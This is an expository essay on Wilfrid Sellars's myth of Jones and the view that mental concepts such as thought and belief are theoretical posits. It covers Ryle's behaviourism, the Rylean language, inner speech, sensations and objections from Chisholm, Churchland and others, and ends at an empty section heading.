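# Sellars's Myth of Jones and the Case That Mental Concepts Are Theoretical Posits

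## The question and the background it needs

The myth of Jones is a story that the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars told to explain how people could have acquired the concept of a thought. He first presented it in lectures at the University of London in March 1956 and published it that year in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. The story concerns everyday explanations of behaviour, such as a neighbour's explanation that a woman left the house with an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. It is not obvious what "believed" and "wanted" stand for here. They might name inner things that the woman can observe by attending to her own mind, or inner things that the neighbour infers because they would explain what she did. Or they might name only a pattern in her behaviour. Sellars defended a version of the second answer, and philosophers have argued ever since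 about how far the comparison with scientific inference holds.

Believing that it will rain is a propositional attitude, a term that goes back to Bertrand Russell. It covers any mental state reported with a "that" clause, such as hoping that the rain will stop or fearing that it won't. "She wanted to stay dry" also fits, since it can be reworded as "she wanted it to be the case that she stayed dry." These states are about something, a property philosophers call intentionality. The belief that it will rain is about the weather even if it doesn't rain. Tables and chairs are not about anything, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, some philosophers took this difference as a reason to think that minds are not made of matter.

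Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and similar states, together with any principles the practice relies on. According to theory-theory, folk psychology is a theory, and its concepts get their meaning the way theoretical terms do. The philosopher Adam Morton introduced the name "theory-theory" in 1980 to point out that "folk psychology is a theory" is itself a theory, and not an obviously true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) quotes the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who finds folk psychology so simple and obvious that "theory" seems almost too grand a word for it. A theory-theorist can accept that nobody recites the principles of folk psychology. Someone who explains why a neighbour took an umbrella need only rely on one, roughly that people do what they believe will get them what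 they want.

Theory-theorists disagree about whether beliefs and desires are inner causes of what people do. Realists hold that they are, but Daniel Dennett compared them to centres of gravity, which help engineers to calculate but are not physical parts of objects.

### What it is to posit something

A theoretical posit is something that people suppose to exist because it would explain what they observe. Sellars's own example is the kinetic theory of gases. Anyone with a cylinder, a piston, a pressure gauge and a thermometer can establish that halving the volume of a gas at a steady temperature roughly doubles its pressure, and that heating a gas in a sealed vessel raises its pressure. The philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap (1966) classed these laws, which do not mention molecules, as empirical because people can measure pressure, volume and temperature with fairly simple techniques.

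The theory starts elsewhere, with a supposition that a gas consists of a vast number of tiny bodies flying about and bouncing off the walls of their container. Take a cubic box of side *L* that holds *N* molecules, each of mass *m*. A molecule that strikes a wall at speed *u* and bounces straight back changes its momentum by 2*mu*. It returns to the same wall after a time 2*L*/*u*, so its average push on the wall is *mu*²/*L*. Now add up the pushes of all the molecules, divide by the area of the wall, and allow for the fact that they move equally in all three dimensions. The result is

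*pV* = *Nm*⟨*v*²⟩/3

where *p* is the pressure, *V* the volume and ⟨*v*²⟩ the average of the squared speeds. Temperature has not yet come in. To bring it in, the theorist adds a link between the two vocabularies: the absolute temperature of the gas is proportional to the average energy of motion of its molecules. It follows that at a fixed temperature the right-hand side stays fixed, so pressure must double when volume halves. A law about gauges and pistons has come out of assumptions about things that nobody had seen.

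Sellars called such links temporary bridges. He took this account of theories from Carnap and others, but thought it left out most of what scientists do when they construct a theory. They usually start with a model and a commentary rather than bare equations. The model is something familiar on which they pattern the posit, and the commentary states where the likeness ends. Small hard balls served as a model for molecules, with a commentary that excluded colour from the comparison. Sellars insisted that this way of reasoning is much older than science. Ordinary people had always used a cruder form of it, explaining some of what they saw by supposing things they did not see.

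The philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out that if a theory did nothing except entail laws that observers already had, they could in principle do without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, Sellars answered that a theory explains why things obey the laws they do. The behavior of gases supports this answer. Gases depart from the simple law at high pressures, and the molecular theory explains that this happens because molecules take up room and attract one another, which matters more when they are crowded together. No one could have learned this from a list of past gauge readings. If beliefs and desires are posits in the same sense, one would expect them to help explain what people do, as well as sum up what they have already done.

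### The two views Sellars inherited

The classical view, which owes most to Descartes, treats thoughts as inner episodes, events in a person that are not observable behaviour. The person who has them knows them directly, and speech has meaning because it expresses them. On this view, the woman is directly aware of her belief about the rain, while her neighbour has to guess at it from her behaviour.

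This view has much to support it. People do think without speaking, and a person usually knows what she is thinking better than anyone else does. But the view makes it hard to explain how we know about other minds. If someone has direct access only to his own mind, he has just one case from which to infer that thoughts lie behind other people's behaviour, and he cannot check the inference.

In *The Concept of Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) called this picture the "official doctrine" and "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine". He argued that it conflicted with what everybody can do. Teachers, magistrates and friends call people careful, stupid or witty, are mostly right, and know how to correct themselves when they are wrong. If those words described events in a hidden stream, nobody could tell whether he had applied them correctly to someone else. Ryle called the error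 behind the doctrine a category mistake. A visitor makes this kind of mistake if he tours the colleges, libraries and laboratories of Oxford and then asks to see the University. He takes the University for one more building, when it is the way the buildings and people he has seen are organised. Ryle thought philosophers make the same sort of mistake when they look for the mind behind intelligent conduct.

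Ryle's own account relies on dispositions. To call a lump of sugar soluble is to say that it would dissolve if someone put it in water, which doesn't require anything to be happening in the sugar while it is dry. Similarly, a skater who believes that the ice is thin is disposed to skate warily, warn others, agree when they say it is thin, and shudder at the thought of falling through. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle calls such statements "inference-tickets" because they entitle us to predict and explain what a person does.

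Ryle argued against going further and positing a hidden process behind the inference ticket. The only use he could find for such a process was to justify inferences that people already made and already knew they were entitled to make. That is a strong objection to a posit that does nothing else, but a weaker one to a posit like the molecule, which explains both the regularity and its breakdown. Sellars used two examples to show the contrast. He thought it would be a mistake to treat the inflammability of wood as a secret burning that becomes visible when the wood goes on the fire, but no mistake to think that the still air of a room is full of molecules in violent motion. One fair way to put the dispute between Ryle and Sellars is to ask whether thoughts are more like the inflammability or the molecules.

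Sellars also suspected that the dispositional account was circular, because explaining what makes behaviour intelligent seems to bring thinking back in. A related difficulty is that a list of what people would do if they believed it will rain has to mention their other mental states, so it can't be a list of behaviour alone. A woman with this belief takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry, remembers where the umbrella is, and doesn't think that the car is waiting at the door.

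It is uncertain how far this counts against Ryle himself. Many readers have taken him to be translating mental talk into statements about behaviour, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* rejects that reading. It says he wanted to remind philosophers that people have public ways of settling disputes about one another's minds, and that any theory that made those ways useless must be wrong. Sellars could agree with Ryle on both points.

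### Why the origin of mental concepts is a problem

Sellars wanted to keep the inner episodes of the classical view, and even a form of privileged access to them, but he rejected its account of how people learn that they have such episodes. "The myth of the given" is his name for the idea that some awareness amounts to knowledge just by occurring, without any learning and without support from anything else the person knows. He objected that people must already have the concept of a kind of thing to notice that something is of that kind, so they cannot get the concept from noticing it.

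Sellars's argument against the given implies that nobody can have acquired the concept of a belief by looking inward and spotting one. A teacher can't point to a belief, as a parent points to a cow, because neither teacher nor pupil can see the other's beliefs. Because Sellars argued case by case, he did not rule out every form of the given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him accordingly credits him with shifting the burden of proof onto those who believe in a given, rather than with a final refutation. Still, anyone who finds the argument persuasive needs another account of where mental concepts come from, and the story of Jones is meant to supply one.

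In Sellars's myth, people have a language that describes public objects and behaviour and lets them say what one another's words mean, but has no words for inner episodes. One of them, Jones, wonders why his neighbours act sensibly even when they are silent. He supposes that something like speech, but without sound or a tongue, goes on inside them and causes what they do and say aloud. He calls these episodes thoughts. His neighbours learn the theory and apply it to one another, and then to themselves. Finally, Jones trains them to report their own thoughts without first observing their own behaviour.

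Sellars described the story of Jones as science fiction, and it is not evidence about prehistory. It can show at most that mental concepts could have begun this way, which is enough to challenge the view that they could only have come from introspection. Whether the concepts people now use are of the kind Jones invented is a separate question. Answering it requires evaluating his proposal as one would any other posit.

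### Judging the posit

Jones has to explain why silent people behave as intelligently as people who are talking their way through a task. The gas theorist had a more definite task, which was to account for measured laws. Jones models thought on speech, but his commentary has to limit the model, because "inner speech" would be plainly false if it implied a hidden tongue. His theory also needs some principles about how thoughts lead to other thoughts and to action, since without them inner speech would be little more than a label. The derivation for gases likewise worked only because there were already laws about how moving bodies collide.

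Such principles might be empirical, so that experience could count against them, or analytic, true by virtue of meaning alone, as "bachelors are unmarried" is usually said to be. If a person never did anything to get what she said she wanted, an observer might conclude that the principle that people try to get what they want had failed. He might equally conclude that she did not really want it, and then it is hard to see what could ever refute the principle.

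The exceptions raise a similar worry. A woman who expects rain and wants to stay dry may still leave the umbrella behind because her hands are full, so the principle needs a ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") clause. Physicists qualify the simple gas law too, but they can say in advance at roughly what pressures it fails. The qualifications in everyday psychology are much vaguer, and a critic will ask whether the qualified principles could ever turn out false.

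In the last step of the story, people report their own thoughts. The woman can tell her neighbour, for example, that she thinks it will rain. The molecular case has no parallel to this, since a gas cannot report how fast its molecules are moving. The woman's report may be independent evidence that she has the thought. But if she makes it out of a habit Jones trained into her, using the words of his theory, then a mistake in the theory could affect all her reports as well.

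The answers bear on whether people could be wrong to think that beliefs exist. On the classical view they could not, because each person is directly aware of her own beliefs. On Ryle's view it is also hard to see how they could, since "she believes it will rain" records tendencies that her neighbours can witness, such as carrying an umbrella, and no discovery about her brain would change what they saw. But if beliefs are posits of a theory, people could be wrong about them, because a theory can be refuted and replaced by a better one. Chemists once explained a good deal about heat by positing caloric, a fluid that flowed from hot things to cold ones, and caloric turned out not to exist.

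In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Paul Churchland (1981) defended eliminative materialism, the thesis that folk psychology is a false theory whose posits scientists will discard rather than identify with brain states. He gave little weight to people's certainty that they have beliefs, observing that people were once just as certain that they could see the heavens turn around the earth each day. If folk psychology is a theory, it could be discarded, but that does not make this outcome likely, so Churchland had to argue separately that it explains too little to be worth keeping.

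Sellars did not accept this conclusion, although the argument for it starts from his own comparison. He thought it misleading to say outright that concepts of thinking are theoretical concepts, and claimed only that the contrast between theory and observation helps us understand them. He also thought that people use the language of beliefs and intentions for much besides describing and explaining. For example, a court asks whether a man intended to deceive in order to decide what to hold him responsible for, and a better theory of what went on in his head would not be enough to decide that.

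## Describing people without words for inner states

Anyone can state the gas laws without mentioning molecules, which is why the laws can count as evidence for molecules. If Jones is to posit thoughts in the same way, his neighbours must already be able to describe one another's behaviour without referring to thoughts. Sellars called their language Rylean, after the view many readers find in Ryle.

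### The Rylean language

Sellars begins with people who can already speak. Their basic words stand for public properties of public objects, such as the colour of a berry or the height of a man. They also have logical words ("and", "or", "not", "all", "some") and, more importantly, subjunctive conditionals, sentences of the form "if this were so, that would happen". These let them talk about dispositions, such as the brittleness of a twig or the irritability of a man. Their words are as vague as ours, so they can call a man irritable without saying exactly how much shouting counts as irritability.

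Sellars next gives the Ryleans words for discussing what utterances mean and whether they are true. They can now say that the German word "rot" means red, or that what a hunter told them about a bear was false. Carnap thought that logic alone supplied the means for such talk, in which case the Ryleans would have had it from the start. Sellars disagreed, but his story does not depend on who was right. He insisted that a statement about meaning is not shorthand for one about causes and effects. Someone who learns that "Es regnet" means it is raining can infer that Germans tend to utter it when English speakers would utter "It is raining", but the statement about its meaning does more than report that tendency.

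Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, argued that to say what a word means is to classify it by its functional role, the part it plays in relation to perception, inference and action. People who have the word "red" respond to red things with it, infer from "this is red" that the thing is coloured, and reach for the red pencil after saying "I will now pick up the red one". The German word "rot" plays the same part. The Ryleans can explain what words mean in this way because the explanation doesn't mention thoughts. They also understand what it is for something to be about something else before they have any notion of inner states that are about things, because an utterance, like a belief, can be about the weather and can be false.

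Finally, Sellars gives the Ryleans crude theories about things they cannot observe, which they use to explain why things that look alike behave differently and why things that look different behave alike. Suppose two grey stones look the same but only one cracks in the fire. A Rylean might guess that the cracked stone had water hidden inside. The guess need not be a good one, as long as the Ryleans regularly make such guesses.

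### A silent chess player

Suppose a woman sits still and silent at a chessboard for ten minutes, then gives up her queen and forces checkmate four moves later. Her Rylean neighbours can say that she is a strong player, since she would beat most people in the village, and that she would have found another way to win if her opponent had refused the queen. They can also say that if someone had asked her in the ninth minute what she was going to do, she would have said, "If he takes the queen, his king has nowhere to go," and that this sentence is about the king and is true.

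In his 1974 paper, Sellars worked out how far such descriptions could go by setting out a view he called verbal behaviourism. On this view, to think that the king is trapped is either to say so aloud, candidly and spontaneously, or to have a short-term propensity to say so. Children start by thinking out loud. Later they learn to keep their thoughts to themselves, as though they had acquired a switch that blocks the propensity. On this account, the chess player spent her ten minutes passing from one blocked propensity to another. Sellars admitted that this picture of thinking was radically oversimplified. He used it mainly to show that people could describe and criticise one another's speech without referring to inner episodes.

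The Ryleans can say that the woman's dispositions changed, but they still can't say why. In the second minute she would have told anyone who asked that she was going to take a bishop, and in the ninth that she was going to give up her queen. Her training was the same at both times, nothing on the board had moved, and she looked no different. When other things look the same but behave differently, the Ryleans devise theories to explain why.

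Ryle might have replied that there was nothing more to look for. In *The Concept of Mind* he imagines a foreigner at a cricket match who can see who bowls and who bats, and asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do their jobs, not an additional job. Similarly, one could say that playing chess thoughtfully is just playing it in a certain manner. This is convincing while the woman is moving her pieces, but less so for the ten minutes when her neighbours could see nothing that she was doing thoughtfully.

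The charge of circularity concerns what makes her move intelligent. A beginner might have given up the queen by accident, and someone who had memorised the position might have done it from habit. Ryle distinguished intelligence from habit by saying that habits come from drill and intelligent capacities from training. But Tripodi, in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*, points out that Ryle also said training stimulates the pupil's own judgement, so that he learns to do things while thinking what he is doing. Ryle thus used thinking to explain intelligent dispositions, which were supposed to explain thinking. This is why Sellars suspected that the account was "covertly circular".

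The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* attributes a related objection to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1957): a description of what someone with a given belief would do has to mention their other mental states, such as the wish to stay dry. A behaviourist might answer this by defining all the mental words together, as one solves simultaneous equations. That would not satisfy Sellars if the definitions still had to mention intelligent behaviour.

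Sellars wrote only of an uncomfortable feeling that the account was circular, and he did not prove that it was. A behaviourist could try to define good play as a tendency to choose moves that improve the chances of winning in a wide range of unfamiliar positions. This definition would distinguish the woman from both the beginner and the memoriser without using the word "thinking". But it would not explain what happened between the second minute and the ninth, and that seems to be the stronger reason for going beyond Ryle.

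### Two kinds of behaviourism

Sellars calls Jones a forerunner of behaviourism, by which he means methodological behaviourism, the rule that psychologists should test their claims against what people observably do. Jones follows this rule, since his only evidence is what his neighbours say and do. But he rejects philosophical behaviourism, the doctrine that mental words can be defined in terms of behaviour. He posits thoughts without defining "thought" in terms of behaviour, just as a physicist does not define "molecule" in terms of gauge readings.

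A methodological behaviourist, as Sellars understood him, can accept that people introspect fairly reliably and that everyday talk about the mind contains much knowledge. He uses that talk only as a source of ideas and builds his own concepts from scratch. Many psychologists of the time went further and tried to define each new concept by observable behaviour. Tripodi calls this requirement "concept formation behaviourism" and associates it with B. F. Skinner, then perhaps the most influential behaviourist. Sellars thought the requirement too strict, because physicists and chemists had never had to work under it.

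The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "methodological behaviourism" more strictly, for the view that psychologists should not concern themselves with mental states at all. Anyone who held that view would have to reject Jones's theory. The same entry counts the demand for behavioural evidence as behaviourism only in a loose sense, and describes it as not very exciting because people also make that demand in ordinary life.

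### Could there be such people?

The Ryleans can discuss what words mean but have no concept of a thought. They can still have thoughts, just as people digested food long before anyone had the concept of digestion. Marras (1973), in *On Sellars' Linguistic Theory of Conceptual Activity*, explains that Sellars accepted the classical claim that thoughts cause meaningful speech, so thought comes first in the "order of being". Speech comes first only in the "order of conceiving", because people understand what a thought is through what they already understand about speech. Marras nevertheless became the best-known defender of the charge that Sellars's story is incoherent.

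One argument for that charge draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a speaker means something by an utterance if he intends it to produce a belief or other response in his hearers, partly by getting them to recognise that intention. If Grice is right, people who talk about what a speaker means are already talking about his intentions, which the Ryleans could not do. Sellars answered in 1974 that people do not always speak for a purpose. A man can decide to look in the next room, but he cannot decide to think there is a burglar in it, and if he blurts out "A burglar!" he need not be trying to affect what anyone believes. Sellars treated this kind of candid speech as basic. The philosopher David Rosenthal replies instead that the Gricean objection depends on the picture of consciousness that belongs to the myth of the given.

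Gauker (2026) objects that Sellars tried to explain meaning without explaining how speakers communicate, which is different from blurting things out. The story doesn't explain this either, because it begins after the Ryleans have learned to talk. Sellars is entitled to begin there unless people can communicate only by attributing beliefs to one another, in which case there could be no Ryleans.

Tripodi cites the psychologist Paul Bloom, who argued that a child of fourteen months already needs a complex web of conceptual and social abilities, sometimes called a theory of mind, to learn even a simple word. Tripodi replies that this knowledge is tacit. Ryleans could rely on it, as speakers rely on grammatical rules they cannot state, and still lack the concept of a thought as an inner episode. He thinks the rest of the dispute is only about words. But if people already had a working grasp of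 other minds, Jones did less than he seems to have done, because he only put into words something his neighbours were already using.

### Hunger and the rejected lover

Even if Ryleans are possible, they may be too strange to tell us anything about human beings. Triplett and deVries debate this in a dialogue, *Is Sellars's Rylean Hypothesis Plausible?* Triplett, the critic, asks how the Ryleans understand hunger. They feel it as we do, so they can hardly have missed it, and nobody could mistake it for a public object like a table. They would therefore have to think of it as a pattern of behaviour. Triplett invents a mock history in which people hunted and ate for generations without knowing they felt hungry. Then a genius noticed that people who chewed a certain leaf stopped looking for food, and guessed that something inside them had been making them look.

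Willem deVries does not find this story absurd. The Ryleans have the concept of going without food, and they can say that a man who has just eaten is acting as if he hadn't. DeVries argues that people can be in an intense state without being forced to form a particular concept of it. Lightning is hard to ignore, yet people long watched it without a concept of electricity. He adds that people usually attend to the world through their sensations, not to the sensations themselves. A man who has just been hit in a fight watches his enemy, and painters have to work hard to notice how things look to them. Triplett answers that hunger is different. A man may sit at home hungry for hours because the weather is too bad for hunting, and during a long fast the hunger fades although the lack of food gets worse. The strength of the feeling therefore doesn't reliably match either his behaviour or his lack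 of food.

In the case of thoughts, Triplett imagines a Rylean who has been turned down by the woman he loves and is too ashamed to tell anyone. For weeks he silently hatches plots and holds imaginary conversations with her. Nothing around him changes to match, so Triplett argues that he would surely realise it was all going on inside him. DeVries replies that the man could describe himself as having conflicting dispositions, one to run to her and one to stay away. Triplett objects that these dispositions are features of the man himself, and that if he also notices that he is silently doing something like talking to her, he has already made Jones's discovery.

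DeVries disagrees, and compares the man to the people who first tempered steel. They could explain that a part had not broken because the steel was tempered, without knowing what tempering did inside the metal. Jones contributed a theory of what happens inside people. The man might think the imaginary conversations really took place in some happier world, as people in some cultures have believed that dreams are journeys to other worlds.

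Triplett finally calls the argument about thoughts a draw, but he does not concede the one about sensations. A Rylean might mistake what he is thinking about for something in the outside world, but he cannot make that mistake with hunger, because hunger is not about anything. This helps Sellars on beliefs and desires, especially since his Jones later explains sensations with a separate theory modelled on physical objects. DeVries suspects that even the lover is a convincing case only because of the words and pictures that go through his head, which deVries does not count as thought proper. Triplett replies that most people would call that thinking.

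### What a fable can show

Whether a draw is good enough depends on what Sellars wanted from the story. Tripodi restates it as the conditional that if the Ryleans, who already talk about meanings and habitually theorise, learned Jones's theory and were trained by him to report their own thoughts, they would acquire our concept of a thought. This could be true even if no such community ever existed, so evidence that none did would not refute it. A critic would have to show that people could learn the theory and receive the training without acquiring the concept. Tripodi, who accepts the Ryleans, thinks that the training fails in this way.

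According to *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument*, Sellars needed only a coherent story of this kind to answer opponents who thought that mental concepts could come only from introspection. Real people might still have been born with these concepts or acquired them through introspection, although his argument against the given was meant to rule out the second possibility.

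Commentators disagree about how realistic the story has to be. Tripodi requires only that it be logically possible. He warns that if Sellars needed more, he failed on his own terms, because the story conflicts with the best theories of how language and human concepts developed. *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument* also requires some empirical plausibility. The further requirement is reasonable, because a Cartesian could grant that the Ryleans are logically possible and still maintain that creatures with minds like ours learn what a thought is by having one.

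Sellars called the story science fiction, but at the end of the essay he asks whether Jones is not mankind itself, partway from the grunts of the cave to the conversation of the drawing room. In 1974 he denied that anyone learns a language in layers, first talk about things and then talk about words. He thought a child gropes towards all of it at once. So the stages of the Rylean language cannot be stages that every child goes through. They make better sense as an order of dependence. People could understand talk about meaning without having the concept of a thought, but they could not have that concept without understanding talk about meaning.

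## Using speech as the model for thought

Jones starts from an ordinary case. A man says "This rope is frayed," puts it down and looks for another. Since the man acts just as sensibly when he says nothing, Jones looks for something other than speech that guides him in both cases.

### Jones's theory

In Sellars's story, Jones proposes that speech is the end of a process that begins inside the speaker. He has no words for what happens inside, so he uses speech as a model for it. Before a man says "This rope is frayed," something happens in him that is like saying "This rope is frayed," and it can happen even if he then says nothing. Jones calls such episodes thoughts or, in terms of his model, "inner speech".

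Sellars illustrates the theory with a hungry person who says aloud "Here is an edible object" and then eats it. Jones holds that the true cause of the eating is the inner counterpart of this sentence, just as it would be if the person ate in silence. The inner episode therefore causes both the remark and the eating. Sellars doesn't argue for treating the two cases alike, but the person would have eaten anyway if a sore throat had kept him from speaking, and it is simpler to posit one cause for both cases than to credit the spoken sentence in one and an inner episode in the other.

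Sellars adds that the thought causes the eating "given his hunger", since someone who had just had dinner might think the same thing and leave the food alone. He also restricts the theory to intelligent behaviour that isn't habitual, so a man who walks home by his usual path need not have an inner sentence for every turning. The theory does cover the chess player's move. By the ninth minute she has had the inner counterpart of "If he takes the queen, his king has nowhere to go," which she had not had in the second minute. This only begins to explain the move, because Jones has yet to say why one thought leads to another. Using the model, he can look for the answer in how one sentence leads to the next when people reason aloud.

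The eating example involves only an assertion. Rosenthal's *Thought, consciousness, and the given* (2025) extends the model to desires. People also say things like "Let it be that the rain stops," and Jones can posit inner states that correspond to those utterances. One such state might cause both an action and a remark about what the action is for, which would explain why people can usually say what they are doing.

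The theory needs a further addition to account for beliefs. A thought is an event, but a woman goes on believing that it will rain while she is counting her change. In later work Sellars treated a belief as a settled disposition to have the corresponding thought when the question comes up. This brings back the sort of dispositions Ryle described, except that they are now dispositions to think as well as to act.

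### What the commentary rules out

Jones immediately limits his model by specifying that inner speech involves no tongue or sound. It is also not verbal imagery, the words that people seem to hear in their heads, and Jones does not yet have the concept of an image. The sentences that ran through the rejected lover's head would therefore at most accompany his thoughts. A person can think without hearing any words, and can have a line of a song in his head without thinking what it says. The reasoning that some language models write out before they answer is not inner speech in Jones's sense either, since it is text that anyone can read.

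Jones also leaves open what thoughts consist of. His theory requires neither a soul nor nerves, though Sellars grants that early peoples may have had good reason to believe that a human being was two things, a body and a soul. Sellars imagines chemists who developed a successful theory before anyone had noticed electricity or magnetism. Their concepts would have been purely chemical, but scientists could still have found out later that some of the things the chemists had posited were electromagnetic. Thoughts might similarly turn out to be brain events. Sellars reported in 1956 that many people already found it reasonable to identify thoughts with events in the cerebral cortex, which they supposed to work somewhat like a calculating machine.

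Such comparisons have led many readers to think that Sellars regarded thoughts as theoretical entities. In *Sellars on thoughts and beliefs*, Parsell holds that this is a misreading and that Sellars only modelled everyday explanation on theoretical reasoning. Rosenthal thinks Sellars clearly did take thoughts to be posits, though posits of a folk theory. The text gives some support to both readings, because Sellars calls thoughts theoretical episodes when Jones introduces them, but does not call the concepts theoretical once people have learned to use them to report their thoughts.

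In Sellars's story, people may learn to think as they learn to talk, and only later become able to think without speaking. So the theory also doesn't imply that people first have thoughts and then choose words to express them.

Jones also has to explain lies. If every utterance ended a process that began with the matching thought, nobody could say what he did not think. Rosenthal replies that a liar only pretends to express a thought, much as an actor does, and accepts that a liar therefore doesn't mean anything by his words. That is hard to believe of someone who has told a detailed and convincing lie. It seems simpler to restrict the theory to candid speech, which Sellars treated as basic, and to explain lying as a more complicated performance that depends on it.

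### Thoughts and chess moves

Jones keeps the vocabulary of meaning from the model. His neighbours already say that utterances are about things and can be false, and he says the same of inner episodes. Sellars stressed that this vocabulary applies to speech first, and that Jones extends it to thoughts by analogy.

Sellars (1962), in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, used a comparison with chess to explain how thoughts can differ from one another even if they have no sound and no specified material. A beginner learns to castle by moving a wooden king two squares towards a rook and putting the rook on the king's other side. But two players in different cities can also castle by telegraphing a few letters, without a wooden king. The message counts as castling because of its place in the game, which depends on the earlier moves that made it legal and the replies it permits. Similarly,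 the thought that it will rain is whatever plays the part in a person's thinking that "It will rain" plays in speech.

This makes it fairly easy to see how a thought could be a brain process. A scientist would have to find brain events that are related to one another, to perception and to action as the theory requires. She would then have explained everything in the concept of a thought, just as someone who has described the telegraph messages and the rules of chess has explained everything about castling.

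### The role of "red"

Sellars had described the relevant kind of role in his 1954 paper *Some Reflections on Language Games*, which distinguished moves from perception into language, within language, and from language into action. Suppose a woman is talking to herself as she picks strawberries.

A speaker looks at a berry in daylight and says, "This is red." Her training makes her respond to red things in good light with that sentence, without inferring it from anything. One could train a parrot to do the same.

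The parrot couldn't reason about "This is red" as the woman does. She infers "This is coloured" and "This isn't green." Because she also accepts that red strawberries are ripe, she concludes "This is ripe." If she finds that she is standing under a red awning, she takes back "This is red," because she knows that white things look red there too.

Finally she says, "I'll pick this one now," and picks it. Someone who regularly said this and then walked away, when nothing prevented her from picking it, would not have learned what the sentence is for.

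When she works in silence, Jones supposes that the same sequence takes place without the sound. He posits an inner episode of seeing that the berry is red, which he models on reporting aloud that it is red. He models her reasoning on the steps from "red" to "ripe", and her decision on "I'll pick this one now." To think of something as red is to be in a state that plays the same role in perception, reasoning and decision that the word "red" plays in speech. Philosophers now call the general view functional role semantics. Sellars devised a notation for it, in which dots on either side of a word make a common noun, so that •red• applies to anything that plays the role of our word "red", including the matching element in a silent thought.

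Sellars argued that the woman could make these moves without first understanding rules for them, because behaviour can fit a pattern, and can occur because of the pattern, without the agent having the pattern in mind. If she had to understand a rule before she could follow it, she would already need a language in which to understand it, and another before that. A honeybee's turns and wiggles make up a dance, and bees make them because dances of that form have led other bees to food, though no bee has a plan of the dance. Evolution fitted the bees' behaviour to the pattern, and adults do the same for a child's speech by correcting her until she conforms to rules that they know.

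Gauker objects that Sellars never explained clearly what the moves are and gave no basis for evaluating them. Training may explain why people go from "red" to "coloured", but people can also train one another to make bad inferences. Gauker adds that Sellars modelled thought only on speech people address to themselves. A theorist who began with conversation might have thought of reasoning as something like an argument between two speakers, with challenges and replies. Jones could adopt that version without giving up his main idea, but he would then need the account of communication that Gauker says is missing.

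### Sensations have a different model

When the woman sees the berry, she thinks that it is red, and it also looks a certain way to her. It might look the same way to a baby who could not think anything about it. Jones develops a second theory to explain this part of perception. He posits impressions, or sensations, as Sellars calls the states that objects produce in a perceiver by acting on the eyes and other sense organs.

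Speech would be a poor model for sensations, since the word "red" is not at all like the colour. Jones instead models them on the perceived objects themselves. He imagines that when someone looks at a red triangle in good light, a red and triangular replica, like a thin wafer, forms inside him. In his commentary on the model, he adds that there is no wafer and that nothing in the perceiver is literally red or triangular. The remaining likeness is structural. Red is more like orange than like blue, and the sensations that these colours normally cause resemble one another in a corresponding pattern.

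Sellars specified that Jones modelled sensations on the presence of a replica, not on seeing one. Seeing that something is red partly involves thinking that it is red, so if Jones had modelled sensations on seeing, he would have built thoughts into them. Sellars believed that philosophers had long confused sensations with thoughts in this way.

This difference affects how thoughts and sensations might fit into a scientific account of the body. The concept of a thought specifies a role and leaves open what material fills it. Because the concept of a sensation also includes something about what the state itself is like, a neuroscientist who had found events with the right causes and effects might still have more to explain. Sellars suspected that a detailed theory of creatures that feel would need variables that do not appear in the theory of mere material objects. Few philosophers have agreed,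 but his theory of thoughts does not depend on this view.

### Chisholm's objection

Roderick Chisholm thought Jones had things the wrong way round, because language gets its meaning from thought. In letters that he and Sellars published in 1958, he argued that thoughts would be about things even if there were no language, but that if thoughts were not about anything, nothing else would be either. In *The Primacy of the Intentional* (1984), he gave the example of the word "Pferd", which he said refers to horses because German speakers use it to express thoughts about horses.

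Sellars could accept that thoughts come before meaningful speech and cause it, because he denied only that people must understand thought first. The molecular theory shows how a cause can be understood after its effect. A billiard ball bounces as it does because of the molecules inside it, yet people came to understand molecules by comparing them with balls. This is not circular, because the molecules explain why balls bounce, while the comparison explains how people got the idea of molecules. Likewise, Jones can explain people's speech as an effect of their thoughts even though he explains what a thought is by comparing it to speech.

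Chisholm objected in a letter to Sellars that if the people in the myth reflected a little on their own statements about meaning, they would see that those statements entail statements about what the speakers think. Rosenthal replies that the inference seems obvious to us only because we have all absorbed Jones's theory, according to which meaningful speech expresses thoughts. This reply cannot refute Chisholm because it assumes that the theory came first. A more neutral objection is that even if no utterance could mean anything without a thought behind it, people might know what an utterance means and know nothing of the thought. Similarly, if there is water in a glass, there is H₂O in it, yet people understood the word "water" for thousands of years without having heard of hydrogen.

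In the 1984 paper Chisholm tried to carry out his own order of explanation without mentioning inner speech. He took as undefined the idea of a person's attributing a property to himself, and built other beliefs out of it. Suppose a man attributes to himself the property of living across the street from exactly one person, who is married. If he does live across from exactly one person, he thereby has a belief about that neighbour. Chisholm then planned to define what words refer to using such beliefs and two more undefined notions, considering and endeavouring.

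Chisholm's proposal is a serious rival because it describes beliefs without relying on concepts drawn from language. He thought we should choose between the two orders of explanation by seeing which gave the simpler set of concepts. But a simple set of concepts might be impossible to learn, and Sellars wanted to explain how people learn mental concepts. Chisholm's account begins with people who attribute properties to themselves, and it doesn't explain how anyone acquires the concept of attributing.

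Rosenthal argues that being conscious of our thoughts does not explain how we get the concept of a thought. To be aware of a thought as a thought about rain, a person must already be able to classify it that way, and it is unclear how consciousness alone could supply the classification. He also dismisses the suggestion that the concept is innate as a colourful way of admitting that we have no explanation. That seems too quick, given the evidence Bloom cites that very young children rely on some grasp of other minds when they learn words. If the concept were innate, Chisholm's side could do without the Myth of Jones and would not need to appeal to introspection.

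### Can two people have the same thought?

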